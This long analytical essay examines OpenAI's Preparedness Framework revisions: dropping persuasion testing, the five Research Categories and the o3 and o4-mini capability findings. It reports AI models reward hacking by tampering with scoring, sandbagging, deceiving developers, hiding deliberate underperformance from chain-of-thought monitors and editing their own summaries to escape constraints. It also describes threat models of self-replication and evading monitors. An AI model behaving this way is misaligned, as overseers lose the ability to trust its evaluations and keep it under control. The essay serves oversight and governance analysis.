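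An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was hard to test before release. He also considered the risk from persuasion more ambiguous than the risk from help with a weapon or a cyberattack. As an example of this ambiguity, Goldman and Kahn cited researchers at Cornell and MIT who had found that talking to a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability could presumably be used to spread them.

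That ambiguity is not a very strong reason to stop measuring persuasion, because OpenAI describes all three of its Tracked Categories as useful for good purposes too. A model that can design a vaccine may also be able to help develop a pathogen, and OpenAI responds by testing the model. The difficulty of testing persuasion is a better reason to stop measuring it.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more worried about the timing. She said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The evidence that OpenAI's models were becoming more persuasive was mixed. ChangeMyView scores had barely differed between models, while MakeMePay scores had risen from 27% for o1 to 36% and then 57%. No model had been rated High for persuasion, so the category was not blocking any releases when OpenAI removed it.

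In 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, The Decoder reported. If he was right, persuasion was one of the areas where an early warning would have been most useful.

The strongest criticism concerns the two upper levels, High and Critical. Mowshowitz agreed that many problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but he did not think any such response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He thought even a High model was too dangerous to leave to others. A Critical model might also convince people that it was not Critical, making the problem harder to discover after release.

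OpenAI replied that many of the challenges require "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited helping to steer C2PA, an industry group that develops technical standards for recording where digital content came from, and supporting state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

These measures could help with fake images or anonymous propaganda, but they would do much less for someone who knowingly talks to a persuasive chatbot. No single company can solve a systemic problem, but OpenAI can still measure its own contribution to it. OpenAI's argument works reasonably well for the Medium models it had in April 2025, but it does not really address what the company would do with a High one.

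Keeping the old thresholds would not have answered that question either, because OpenAI had no reliable test for whether a model had reached the High threshold. A Research Category would have been the obvious compromise, since it would have committed OpenAI to developing better tests without limiting releases.

### What experiments with people have found

Later experiments measured what OpenAI's tests had left out, which is how far a conversation with an AI model changes people's opinions.

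In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* that tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. The experiments covered 707 political issues and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. People who talked to the version designed to be as persuasive as possible ended up, on average, 15.9 points closer to its position than a control group. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 26.1 points. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

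Lin and colleagues published a study of elections in *Nature* the same month. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect measured for political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

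The results differ between countries, which is a reason not to generalise from any one of them. How often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how often it succeeds, so judging a model by that frequency is also risky.

None of these effects is close to Critical. Moving people 16 points on one issue is far short of being able to convince almost anyone of anything, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting against one's own interests. Whether the effects count as Medium or High is less clear. They are larger than most campaign managers could expect from an advertisement, but the participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

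Finding an audience is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use every day. If the chatbot began to favour one side, because of a decision by the company or a fault in its training, the bias would reach those existing users. Rules against misuse by customers would not prevent this, although the Model Spec might.

The experiments also weaken the argument that nobody can measure persuasion before release. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to conversations and compared their opinions with those of a control group, much as OpenAI had suggested in its sample Scorecard. Such an experiment costs more than having two models play a game, but a large AI company could afford it. It would still not show whether a shift in opinion could lead to thousands of deaths, so persuasion might still not meet the criterion as OpenAI worded it.

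In the largest study, tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than one point on average, so personalisation mattered less than OpenAI had suggested. Salvi and colleagues had reported a bigger advantage earlier in 2025, in a 900-person study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent in a debate, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The Salvi study was far smaller and used a different design.

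Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and that instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. With such training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This gives some support to both sides. If people can turn a small, freely available model into an effective persuader, OpenAI cannot solve the problem by holding back its own models, and a response from society is necessary. But testing only the standard version of a model would also miss much of its potential to persuade. The 2023 version already addressed this by calling for tests on models trained specifically for the misuse in question.

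The experiments give less reason to think labels would help. Participants in the election study knew they were talking to an AI, and many changed their minds anyway.

### After the removal

OpenAI does not appear to have made persuasion a regular part of its Preparedness testing again. The Preparedness findings in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The safety overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and several other subjects, but not persuasion.

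The Astra card does include a related test for users under 18. OpenAI checks how well the model follows OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance, such as not presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. This covers one of the concerns OpenAI raised in February 2025, but it doesn't measure how much influence the model could have if somebody told it to manipulate a user.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to the new laws, brings persuasion back in another form by listing "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. Its definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion, so it covers much of what OpenAI had worried about at the old High level.

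OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand. In May 2026, fifteen months after saying it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, OpenAI said it was "still in the early stages" of developing a way to assess the risk.

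## The five Research Categories and what they commit OpenAI to

When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, it kept five other areas in the Preparedness Framework on a second list, the Research Categories. Unlike the Tracked Categories, these have no High or Critical levels, and OpenAI does not promise to test them at every covered release. It lists a "potential response" for each one.

| Category | What it covers | Place in the 2023 version | Potential response |
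|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Model autonomy | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use, so that the tests mislead | No area of its own | Test in a way that overcomes it, or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score |
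| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and breaking the law, to a degree that amounts to severe harm | Model autonomy | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Working against the protections placed on the model, for example by deceiving people or planting flaws in safety code | Partly under persuasion, which included deception | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, safeguards that hold up against the behaviour |
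| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | CBRN | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting an area on this list. It may need more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it may do no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other risks. Sandbagging is a clear example of the second. Hiding skill in a biology test hurts nobody directly, but OpenAI might then release the model with too little protection. Better tests could therefore turn replication into a Tracked Category, but sandbagging might never qualify by itself, even if OpenAI learned to measure it well.

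### The split of model autonomy

In 2023, OpenAI tracked model autonomy as one area because it reasoned that autonomy would let people carry out large-scale misuse that could adapt and evade attempts to shut it down. A model would also need autonomy to improve itself, acquire resources or copy itself outside the company.

A single rating for all of this was hard to interpret. Readers who saw only o3-mini's Medium rating could not have known that it was based on coding, not on anything close to replication.

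OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because it saw a distinct danger that AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly, in a way that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. It also measured self-improvement with different tests. OpenAI wrote that its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication, meaning its accounts of how these abilities would lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough for tracking. It left open the possibility of making both Tracked Categories later.

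That is a good argument for separating the three, but a weaker one for leaving two of them without any level, since OpenAI had already tested o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on some practical steps towards replication. OpenAI seems to have lacked a convincing account of how a self-copying model would kill thousands of people without also being good at hacking or biology.

OpenAI kept two parts of the old persuasion category, moving social engineering to Long-range Autonomy and deception to Undermining Safeguards. The second move shifted the focus from whether a model can influence people in general, which persuasion tests measure, to whether it would mislead the people and systems that oversee it.

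In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman counted one sentence in the 2023 version about misalignment, the problem of models acting against what their developers intend. That sentence required dependable evidence that a model at Critical would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. He found it "extremely frustrating" because OpenAI did not explain how it would obtain such evidence or how much would be enough. He thought adding the Research Categories was good, but he doubted that OpenAI had a plan for a model that undermined its safeguards unnoticed.

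### Nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of CBRN for more practical reasons. Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but building a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI's tests of Deep Research, which used no classified information, had the same limit. Such tests can show how well a model handles public knowledge, but not whether it could work out the missing classified steps, which is what a weapon-maker would most need.

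The physical obstacles make this gap less alarming than it would be in biology. OpenAI noted in 2023 that enabling novices to create CBRN threats was especially serious for biology and chemistry, because the materials were easier to obtain. But the argument applies better to nuclear bombs than to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI said it would put nuclear risks first because they were likely to be much more severe, and that its nuclear work would also inform its research on radiological weapons.

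As a result, a model could now become very helpful to someone making a radiological weapon without crossing a threshold. Under the 2023 version, helping a person with basic training to create any CBRN threat was enough for a High rating. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building these weapons and tests whether they do, but as part of its general safety work.

A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought all four CBRN threats back under one heading, but it still defined the tier that corresponds to High only for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeated the point about classified information and promised further research.

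### Commitments with and without conditions

Some of OpenAI's commitments apply to all five categories, whatever its latest model can do. OpenAI will develop the threat models further, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It will also review each category periodically and send the results to the SAG, which decides whether to recommend changes to the company's practices or to the framework.

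These are commitments to do research, with no deadline, no minimum number of tests and no result that would delay a release. Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI's separate promise to publish capability results for major releases mentions only the Tracked Categories. Readers can therefore expect a biology result with each major model, but may have to wait for a summary on sandbagging.

The responses in the table go further. Those for Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards depend on a High or Critical finding in a Tracked Category, but the other three do not. OpenAI could therefore need a cautious estimate for a model that sandbags even if every test placed it below High, which is probably when the estimate would matter most.

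OpenAI decides whether a model is High partly from its test scores, and a model that sandbags could lower those scores. If OpenAI did not notice, it would conclude that the model was below High and that neither of the two conditional responses applied.

When a model does need a safeguards report on misalignment, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
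- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations.
- It understands and follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action.
- The model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the second and third claims, which OpenAI proposed to support partly with behavioural tests and the record of earlier models. A model that rarely misbehaves might do nothing wrong during testing but misbehave after release. The last two claims are more promising because they do not require OpenAI to know what the model is trying to do, although he expected flaws in how OpenAI would test them.

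### Replication without a threshold

Hypothetically, a model could earn money online, rent servers and keep copies of itself running with almost no human help, while being poor at hacking, no use to a weapon-maker, and not good enough at AI research to reach High for self-improvement.

Under the 2023 version, this model would have been rated Critical for autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The company could not have released the model or developed it further until its post-mitigation rating came down.

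Under the April 2025 version, the same model crosses no threshold. It might not even fit the new Research Category. To fit, a model's actions must add up to severe harm, and it must be able to cause that harm without using abilities from a Tracked Category, so a model that quietly paid its own server bills would not qualify.

If OpenAI found a model that met it, the listed response would be to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then have to write the thresholds and decide what they required. It could pause the model in the meantime, but the category does not require a pause.

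A model this capable would probably also be good at hacking or AI research, so it might fall under one of the Tracked Categories first. Still, OpenAI dropped a simple rule about an ability it had once placed at the top of its scale, and committed instead to studying the problem and possibly writing a new rule.

### o3 as the first case

OpenAI published the first evidence relevant to these categories one day after creating them. METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had examined o3 and o4-mini before their release, and OpenAI summarised their findings in the system card.

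METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini. It estimated that, with 50% reliability, o3 could complete tasks lasting about an hour and a half and o4-mini could complete tasks lasting about an hour and a quarter. Both results exceeded those of other public models and METR's projections from past trends. They are relevant to Long-range Autonomy, though completing a 90-minute task falls far short of carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack.

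METR also detected reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in roughly 1% of all o3's attempts. The rate was much higher in one task about making code run faster, where o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments (about 21%).

An undetected reward hack makes a model look more capable than it is, so METR counted successful hacks as zero. Sandbagging has the opposite effect. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

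Apollo Research found sandbagging in some of its tests. Both models scored lower than o1 for scheming, but they still sometimes deceived developers or users when this helped them reach a goal. In one case, o3 promised not to use a particular tool and then used it. Apollo had given the models goals and strongly pushed them to pursue those goals, so its results are stronger evidence that o3 can behave this way than that it often does.

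Neither group thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe. METR added that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance that it is safe, and suggested that testing during development might be important.

The SAG had determined that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three Tracked Categories, so the new rules did not require OpenAI to produce a safeguards report on misalignment or to show that its safeguards would work against the deception Apollo Research had seen.

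The response to sandbagging is harder to dismiss, because it applies at any level of capability. Apollo Research's finding gave OpenAI a reason to check whether o3 had underperformed in its biology, hacking and research tests, or to add a margin to the scores. But OpenAI had called the response "potential", so it could argue that it did not have to do either.

Reward hacking fits the categories poorly. It can make a test misleading, so the definition of Sandbagging might cover it, but a cautious upper estimate would not help when reward hacking has already made the score too high.

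OpenAI kept its promise to share findings by publishing the summaries and linking to METR's full report. It had already published similar outside tests for o1, so the new categories may not have changed much. For o3, they mainly served as labels for problems that would have mattered more if OpenAI had rated the model High.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The wording of Long-range Autonomy became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

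The April 2025 version calls for safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High for cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated California's AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

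The text gives each side some support. OpenAI's phrase comes from its description of the risk, where it explains that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might escape the company's controls. But the list of required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition. Stein-Perlman had pointed out this ambiguity in April 2025, ten months before the dispute.

The Midas Project's reading seems better. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is already one of the five claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report on misalignment. If OpenAI believed its model lacked autonomy, it could say so in that report and give the evidence, so it would not need a separate rule excusing it from the requirement.

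OpenAI may still have been right about the model. It advertised GPT-5.3-Codex for "long-running tasks", but a long programming job that a person can steer is much easier than a complete cyberattack without direction. However, OpenAI had left Long-range Autonomy off the tracked list because the area was immature, and by its own interpretation, it was now using a judgment about that area to decide whether a High model needed protection.

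### The categories in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish results on these subjects since GPT-5, though mostly outside the Preparedness findings. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model deceived less often than o3 but still sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI reported deception tests alongside tests for disallowed content, and used the results in that part of the card mainly to check that a new model had not become worse.

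The formal verdicts concern the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI gave one for each in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), and again for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five Research Categories appears to have become a Tracked Category by November 2026, 19 months after OpenAI created them.

Astra is the most important case because it was Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, so the conditional responses applied. OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of Astra's hacking skills and "ability to act autonomously". Its plans covered both misuse by customers and harmful actions the model might initiate itself.

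The tests related to Undermining Safeguards gave mixed results. Testers told Astra to attack a decoy system while a monitor read its chain of thought. When they also mentioned the monitor to Astra, the monitor caught fewer of the successful attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, including a much better ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, but did not test whether Astra could escape detection.

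Sandbagging was a bigger problem. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

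Astra did this because it was told to, but the result still weakens any finding based on a low score. For instance, OpenAI placed Astra below High for self-improvement partly because it scored 78% on a test of fixing faulty research experiments, under the indicator threshold. That conclusion is sound only if Astra was not deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI already has a good method for a related problem, refusals that lower a model's score. Astra refused many of the biology questions, so OpenAI also calculated its scores with every refusal counted as correct. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. The method works because OpenAI can see which answers are refusals. It would have to guess how much to add for deliberate mistakes, because they look like ordinary ones.

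In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also introduced a regular process for disclosing cases of misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. In one case, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case for investigation and request its publication, but technical staff make the decision.

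OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to the card for a new model. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from a promise to share summaries "where feasible". The new process is more useful, but OpenAI warned that individual reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

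### Whether the categories should have thresholds

The main criticism of the Research Categories is that no result in them requires OpenAI to act, so it could find steadily worse behaviour for years and still comply with the framework. The categories have no thresholds, the framework lists only potential responses, and Stein-Perlman could not tell whether or when OpenAI would measure them.

OpenAI replies, in effect, that it cannot base a threshold on something it does not yet know how to measure. METR's results for o3 support this. If OpenAI had set a 5% limit on reward hacking, whether o3 passed would have depended on which tasks the testers chose, because its rate was 1% overall but 21% on one task.

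This is a strong argument against numerical limits, but a threshold can also be defined in words. OpenAI defined the High threshold for self-improvement by comparing a model to a research assistant, without naming a test score. It had also defined replication in words in 2023, and could have kept that definition and required a pause or an outside review if the SAG thought a model might meet it.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three provisional tiers for loss of control, which covers much of this area. A model in the first tier can deceive in narrow situations when heavily prompted, and may underperform if told to. A model in the second can reliably evade many kinds of tests and monitoring. A model in the third can work independently for long periods and hide its efforts to escape control, such as gathering resources while people try to stop it.

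OpenAI calls all of these tiers except those for self-improvement "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. That seems a reasonable way to handle an immature measure, and OpenAI could have done the same in April 2025. Astra's test results already resemble parts of the second tier, since Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor that read its chain of thought, though it could not evade every kind of monitoring.

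By August 2026, OpenAI was imposing some requirements without waiting for the categories to mature. It required monitoring whenever it trained models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with reinforcement learning or evaluated them with tools. The monitors check for attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These rules address much the same danger as Undermining Safeguards, but the monitoring requirement depends on a model's general capability, so OpenAI does not first have to measure how deceptive the model is.

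## What OpenAI found for o3 and o4-mini, compared with the earlier ratings

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI announced that o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released with it, were below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This was the first finding under the April 2025 framework. Fifty days earlier, OpenAI had rated Deep Research, which ran on an early version of o3, Medium in all four of the 2023 framework's areas. o3 matched or beat Deep Research on most of the tests for which OpenAI published comparable scores, so the different ratings are not evidence that o3 was less dangerous.

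### The protections OpenAI added anyway

Because neither model reached High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still released both models with new protections, mainly a monitor for biological and chemical risk. The monitor is a separate reasoning model that can block dangerous answers.

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from people who had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help. They had flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor would have missed four of these. Its recall, the share of dangerous cases it catches, was therefore 98.7%.

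The simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them, and OpenAI said it relied on human monitoring for those cases. OpenAI also did not report how often the monitor blocks harmless questions. Recall does not measure this, since a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%. Recall also depends heavily on the test examples. Three months later, the second monitor for ChatGPT agent caught only 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

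The other protections, such as filtering the training data and tracking hacking groups, were mostly the same as for Deep Research. OpenAI no longer listed persuasion monitoring or investigations of influence operations, although it may have continued that work under its other policies.

In February, OpenAI gave Deep Research's Medium ratings as one reason for its stronger protections, but in April it cited only the growing abilities of its reasoning models. The new monitor suggests that OpenAI did not need a Medium rating to add protections, at least in biology.

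### Biology and chemistry

In February, OpenAI wrote that Deep Research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, "which meets our medium risk threshold". In April, it made the same finding about o3 and o4-mini but left out the clause about the medium risk threshold.

OpenAI also repeated its warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Although it had published a new definition of High the day before, it used the same phrase as in February, writing that this would cross "our high risk threshold".

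The evidence came from four sets of questions:

- **Making a biological weapon.** The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% on all five stages, as Deep Research had. The released versions refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI again described this test as close to saturation, so it was of little use for telling o3 and Deep Research apart.
- **Tacit knowledge.** o3 scored above the 63% of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile and below the 80% of the experts' consensus answers. Browsing added seven points to the released o3's score and nothing to o4-mini's.
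- **Virology.** All the models beat the human average of 40% on SecureBio's 350 questions, but so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for CBRN.
- **Faulty laboratory protocols.** The helpful-only o3 with browsing was the only model that did not score below the median expert, at 42%.

The result on laboratory protocols is the most informative. Deep Research had scored 28%, and the best version of o3 scored at least 14 points higher. The experts in the comparison were 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI had adapted the questions from a published set, and o3 may have benefited from online discussion of them. Still, OpenAI's models had always trailed the typical expert on this practical skill, and OpenAI did not mention in its summary that this had changed.

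The High threshold depends on how much a model helps novices, but none of the four tests involved any. So the SAG had to infer what a novice could do from scores that mostly compared the models with scientists.

### Cybersecurity

o3 solved 89% of the high-school CTF challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones, with twelve attempts at each and no browsing. o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%, which is close to what Deep Research had achieved. OpenAI judged that neither model had done well enough on the professional challenges to reach High, but did not publish the score that would have been enough.

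OpenAI also had results from a cyber range, the kind of simulated network it had said in February it would build. The harder of its two scenarios imitates a small online retailer. The model starts with access to one computer and has to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. On the way it must find a badly protected server, take a password from it, log in to the shop's website and exploit a known flaw there. Each step uses a familiar technique, but the model has to find the weaknesses and work out the order in which to use them. The easier scenario has only two computers and a shorter path.

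OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help. The model got twelve attempts when it had only the goal or a rough plan, and one attempt when it had part of the solution code.

| Help given | Models that solved the online retailer | Models that solved the easier scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | None | None |
| A rough plan | None | None |
| Part of the solution code | o3, o4-mini | o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini |

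Even with a rough plan, o3 could not finish an operation against a simple network. This is better evidence than the CTF results that o3 was below High, because one way to reach the new threshold is to automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.

The table doesn't show some of the models' progress. Without help, o4-mini reached every milestone that OpenAI measured in the easier scenario, but it failed to carry out the final exploit properly. In the online retailer scenario, both new models got much further with a rough plan than without one, but got stuck when they had to run their own code on the web server. OpenAI expected later models to do better and had already started building harder tests.

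Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models separately on 36 challenges.

| Pattern Labs' tests | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, average success rate | 51% | 51% |
| Simulated network attacks, average success rate | 29% | 25% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, average success rate | 29% | 34% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
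| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each model solved 23 challenges. Pattern Labs saw some strategic planning, but also saw a model treat a minor setback as a serious failure and abandon its whole approach. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give "only limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker. This is one of the card's few judgements about how useful o3 would be to a person, because the model worked alone in most of the tests.

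### AI self-improvement

o3 was a better programmer than the earlier models, but there was less evidence that it was a better researcher. Its helpful-only version fixed 71% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68% for Deep Research. OpenAI wrote that this showed an ability to "competently execute well-specified coding tasks". It had used nearly the same words about Deep Research, for which it said this ability justified a Medium rating. For o3, it went on to say that such tasks were much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant.

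On the test based on OpenAI's own code, o3 reproduced 44% of employees' code changes ("pull requests") and o4-mini reproduced 39%. OpenAI chose these tasks to measure progress towards automating the job of its research engineers, so o3's score deserves some attention. But these were the same fully described tasks as before, not open-ended research.

PaperBench tests research more directly by having a model reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI divides the work into 8,316 small tasks that it can grade separately. o3 scored 18%, below o1's 23% and o4-mini's 24%. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o1 remained the best at choosing between other engineers' proposals.

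These results support the finding that o3 was below High, but the new threshold depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI tested what o3 could do alone and did not report how much faster its researchers worked when they used it.

### The three models side by side

The table compares o3 with the two models OpenAI rated under the 2023 version. All the CTF scores are from tests without browsing.

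| Area or test | o1 | Deep Research | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry (CBRN in 2023)** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Below High** |
| Five stages of making a weapon, versions that don't refuse | Good on four, poor on ideation | Above 20% on all five | Above 20% on all five |
| Virology questions (human average 40%) | 59% | 55% (62% pre-mitigation) | Above 40% |
| Faulty protocols (median expert 42%) | Below 42% | 28% | Below 42%, except the helpful-only version with browsing |
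| Tacit knowledge (experts' consensus 80%) | 57–80% | 68% (72% with browsing) | 63–80% |
| **Cybersecurity** | **Low** | **Medium** | **Below High** |
| High-school CTF | 46% | 82% | 89% |
| Collegiate CTF | 13% | 55% | 68% |
| Professional CTF | 13% | 47% | 59% |
| **AI self-improvement (model autonomy in 2023)** | **Low** | **Medium** | **Below High** |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 68% | 71% (helpful-only) |
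| OpenAI's internal code changes | 30 points below Deep Research | 30 points above o1 | 44% |
| PaperBench | 23% | Not reported | 18% |
| **Persuasion** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Not rated** |

Hacking and coding improved most between o1 and Deep Research, before OpenAI revised its framework, and less from Deep Research to o3. OpenAI does not report the number of CTF challenges at each level, but if there were 40 professional ones, the rise from 47% to 59% would mean about five more solved.

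### Rating o3 under the 2023 definitions

OpenAI never published a rating of o3 under the 2023 framework. The ratings below are inferences from OpenAI's published results, that framework's definitions and how OpenAI applied them to earlier models.

| Area in 2023 | Likely rating for o3 | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat | OpenAI reported no tests on novel, radiological or nuclear threats |
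| Cybersecurity | Medium | o3 beat Deep Research at every CTF level | Pattern Labs expected o3 to be of limited help to an attacker |
| Model autonomy | Medium | o3 did better on SWE-bench Verified than two models already rated Medium | OpenAI reported no tests of acquiring resources |
| Persuasion | Cannot be judged | None | OpenAI reported no persuasion tests |

**CBRN** is the easiest category to judge, because OpenAI's finding about experts closely matches the 2023 definition of Medium. A High rating is harder to rule out. Under the 2023 framework, helping an expert develop a novel threat was enough for High, and OpenAI did not report having specialists test o3 for this, although specialists had tested o1 and Deep Research.

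The **cybersecurity** rating depends on whether one follows the old definition of Medium or OpenAI's practice. Pattern Labs' conclusion suggests that o3 might not have made human attackers productive enough to meet the definition. But OpenAI had rated Deep Research Medium on its CTF scores alone, and o3 scored higher, so OpenAI would almost certainly have rated o3 Medium too. o4-mini probably also belongs at Medium, since its scores were much closer to Deep Research's than to those of any model rated Low.

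o3 would probably not have reached High. At every level, it scored lower without browsing than Deep Research had with browsing, and OpenAI had still placed Deep Research below High.

For **model autonomy**, the SWE-bench Verified comparison is fair because o3-mini, Deep Research and o3 used the same kind of internal tools. A High rating required the ability to do open-ended research on a real codebase, which a model that scores 18% on PaperBench probably can't do yet.

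**Persuasion** cannot be rated without evidence. Medium would only be a guess, though a natural one, since OpenAI had given that rating to every model from GPT-4o to Deep Research.

On this reading, o3's overall rating would have been Medium, the highest the 2023 version allowed for release. OpenAI could have released o3 under either version, unless the model's persuasive ability had been rated High. The new rules changed how OpenAI described o3 but probably didn't affect its decision to release the model.

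This is also why "below High" does not mean safer than "Medium". It covers roughly everything that OpenAI used to call Low or Medium.

The released o3 may have been harder to misuse than Deep Research in some ways. It had the new biological monitor, and it avoided unsafe content 97% of the time on the StrongReject jailbreak test, compared with 93% for Deep Research. But the "below High" rating doesn't account for either difference, because it describes what a model can do.

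### How the testing changed

The old and new ratings also followed different testing rules. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no protections and were fine-tuned for "the particular misuse vector". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A tester might train a model on laboratory records, then check whether it had become more useful to someone making a pathogen.

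The April 2025 version requires less. OpenAI has to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Overall, he was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

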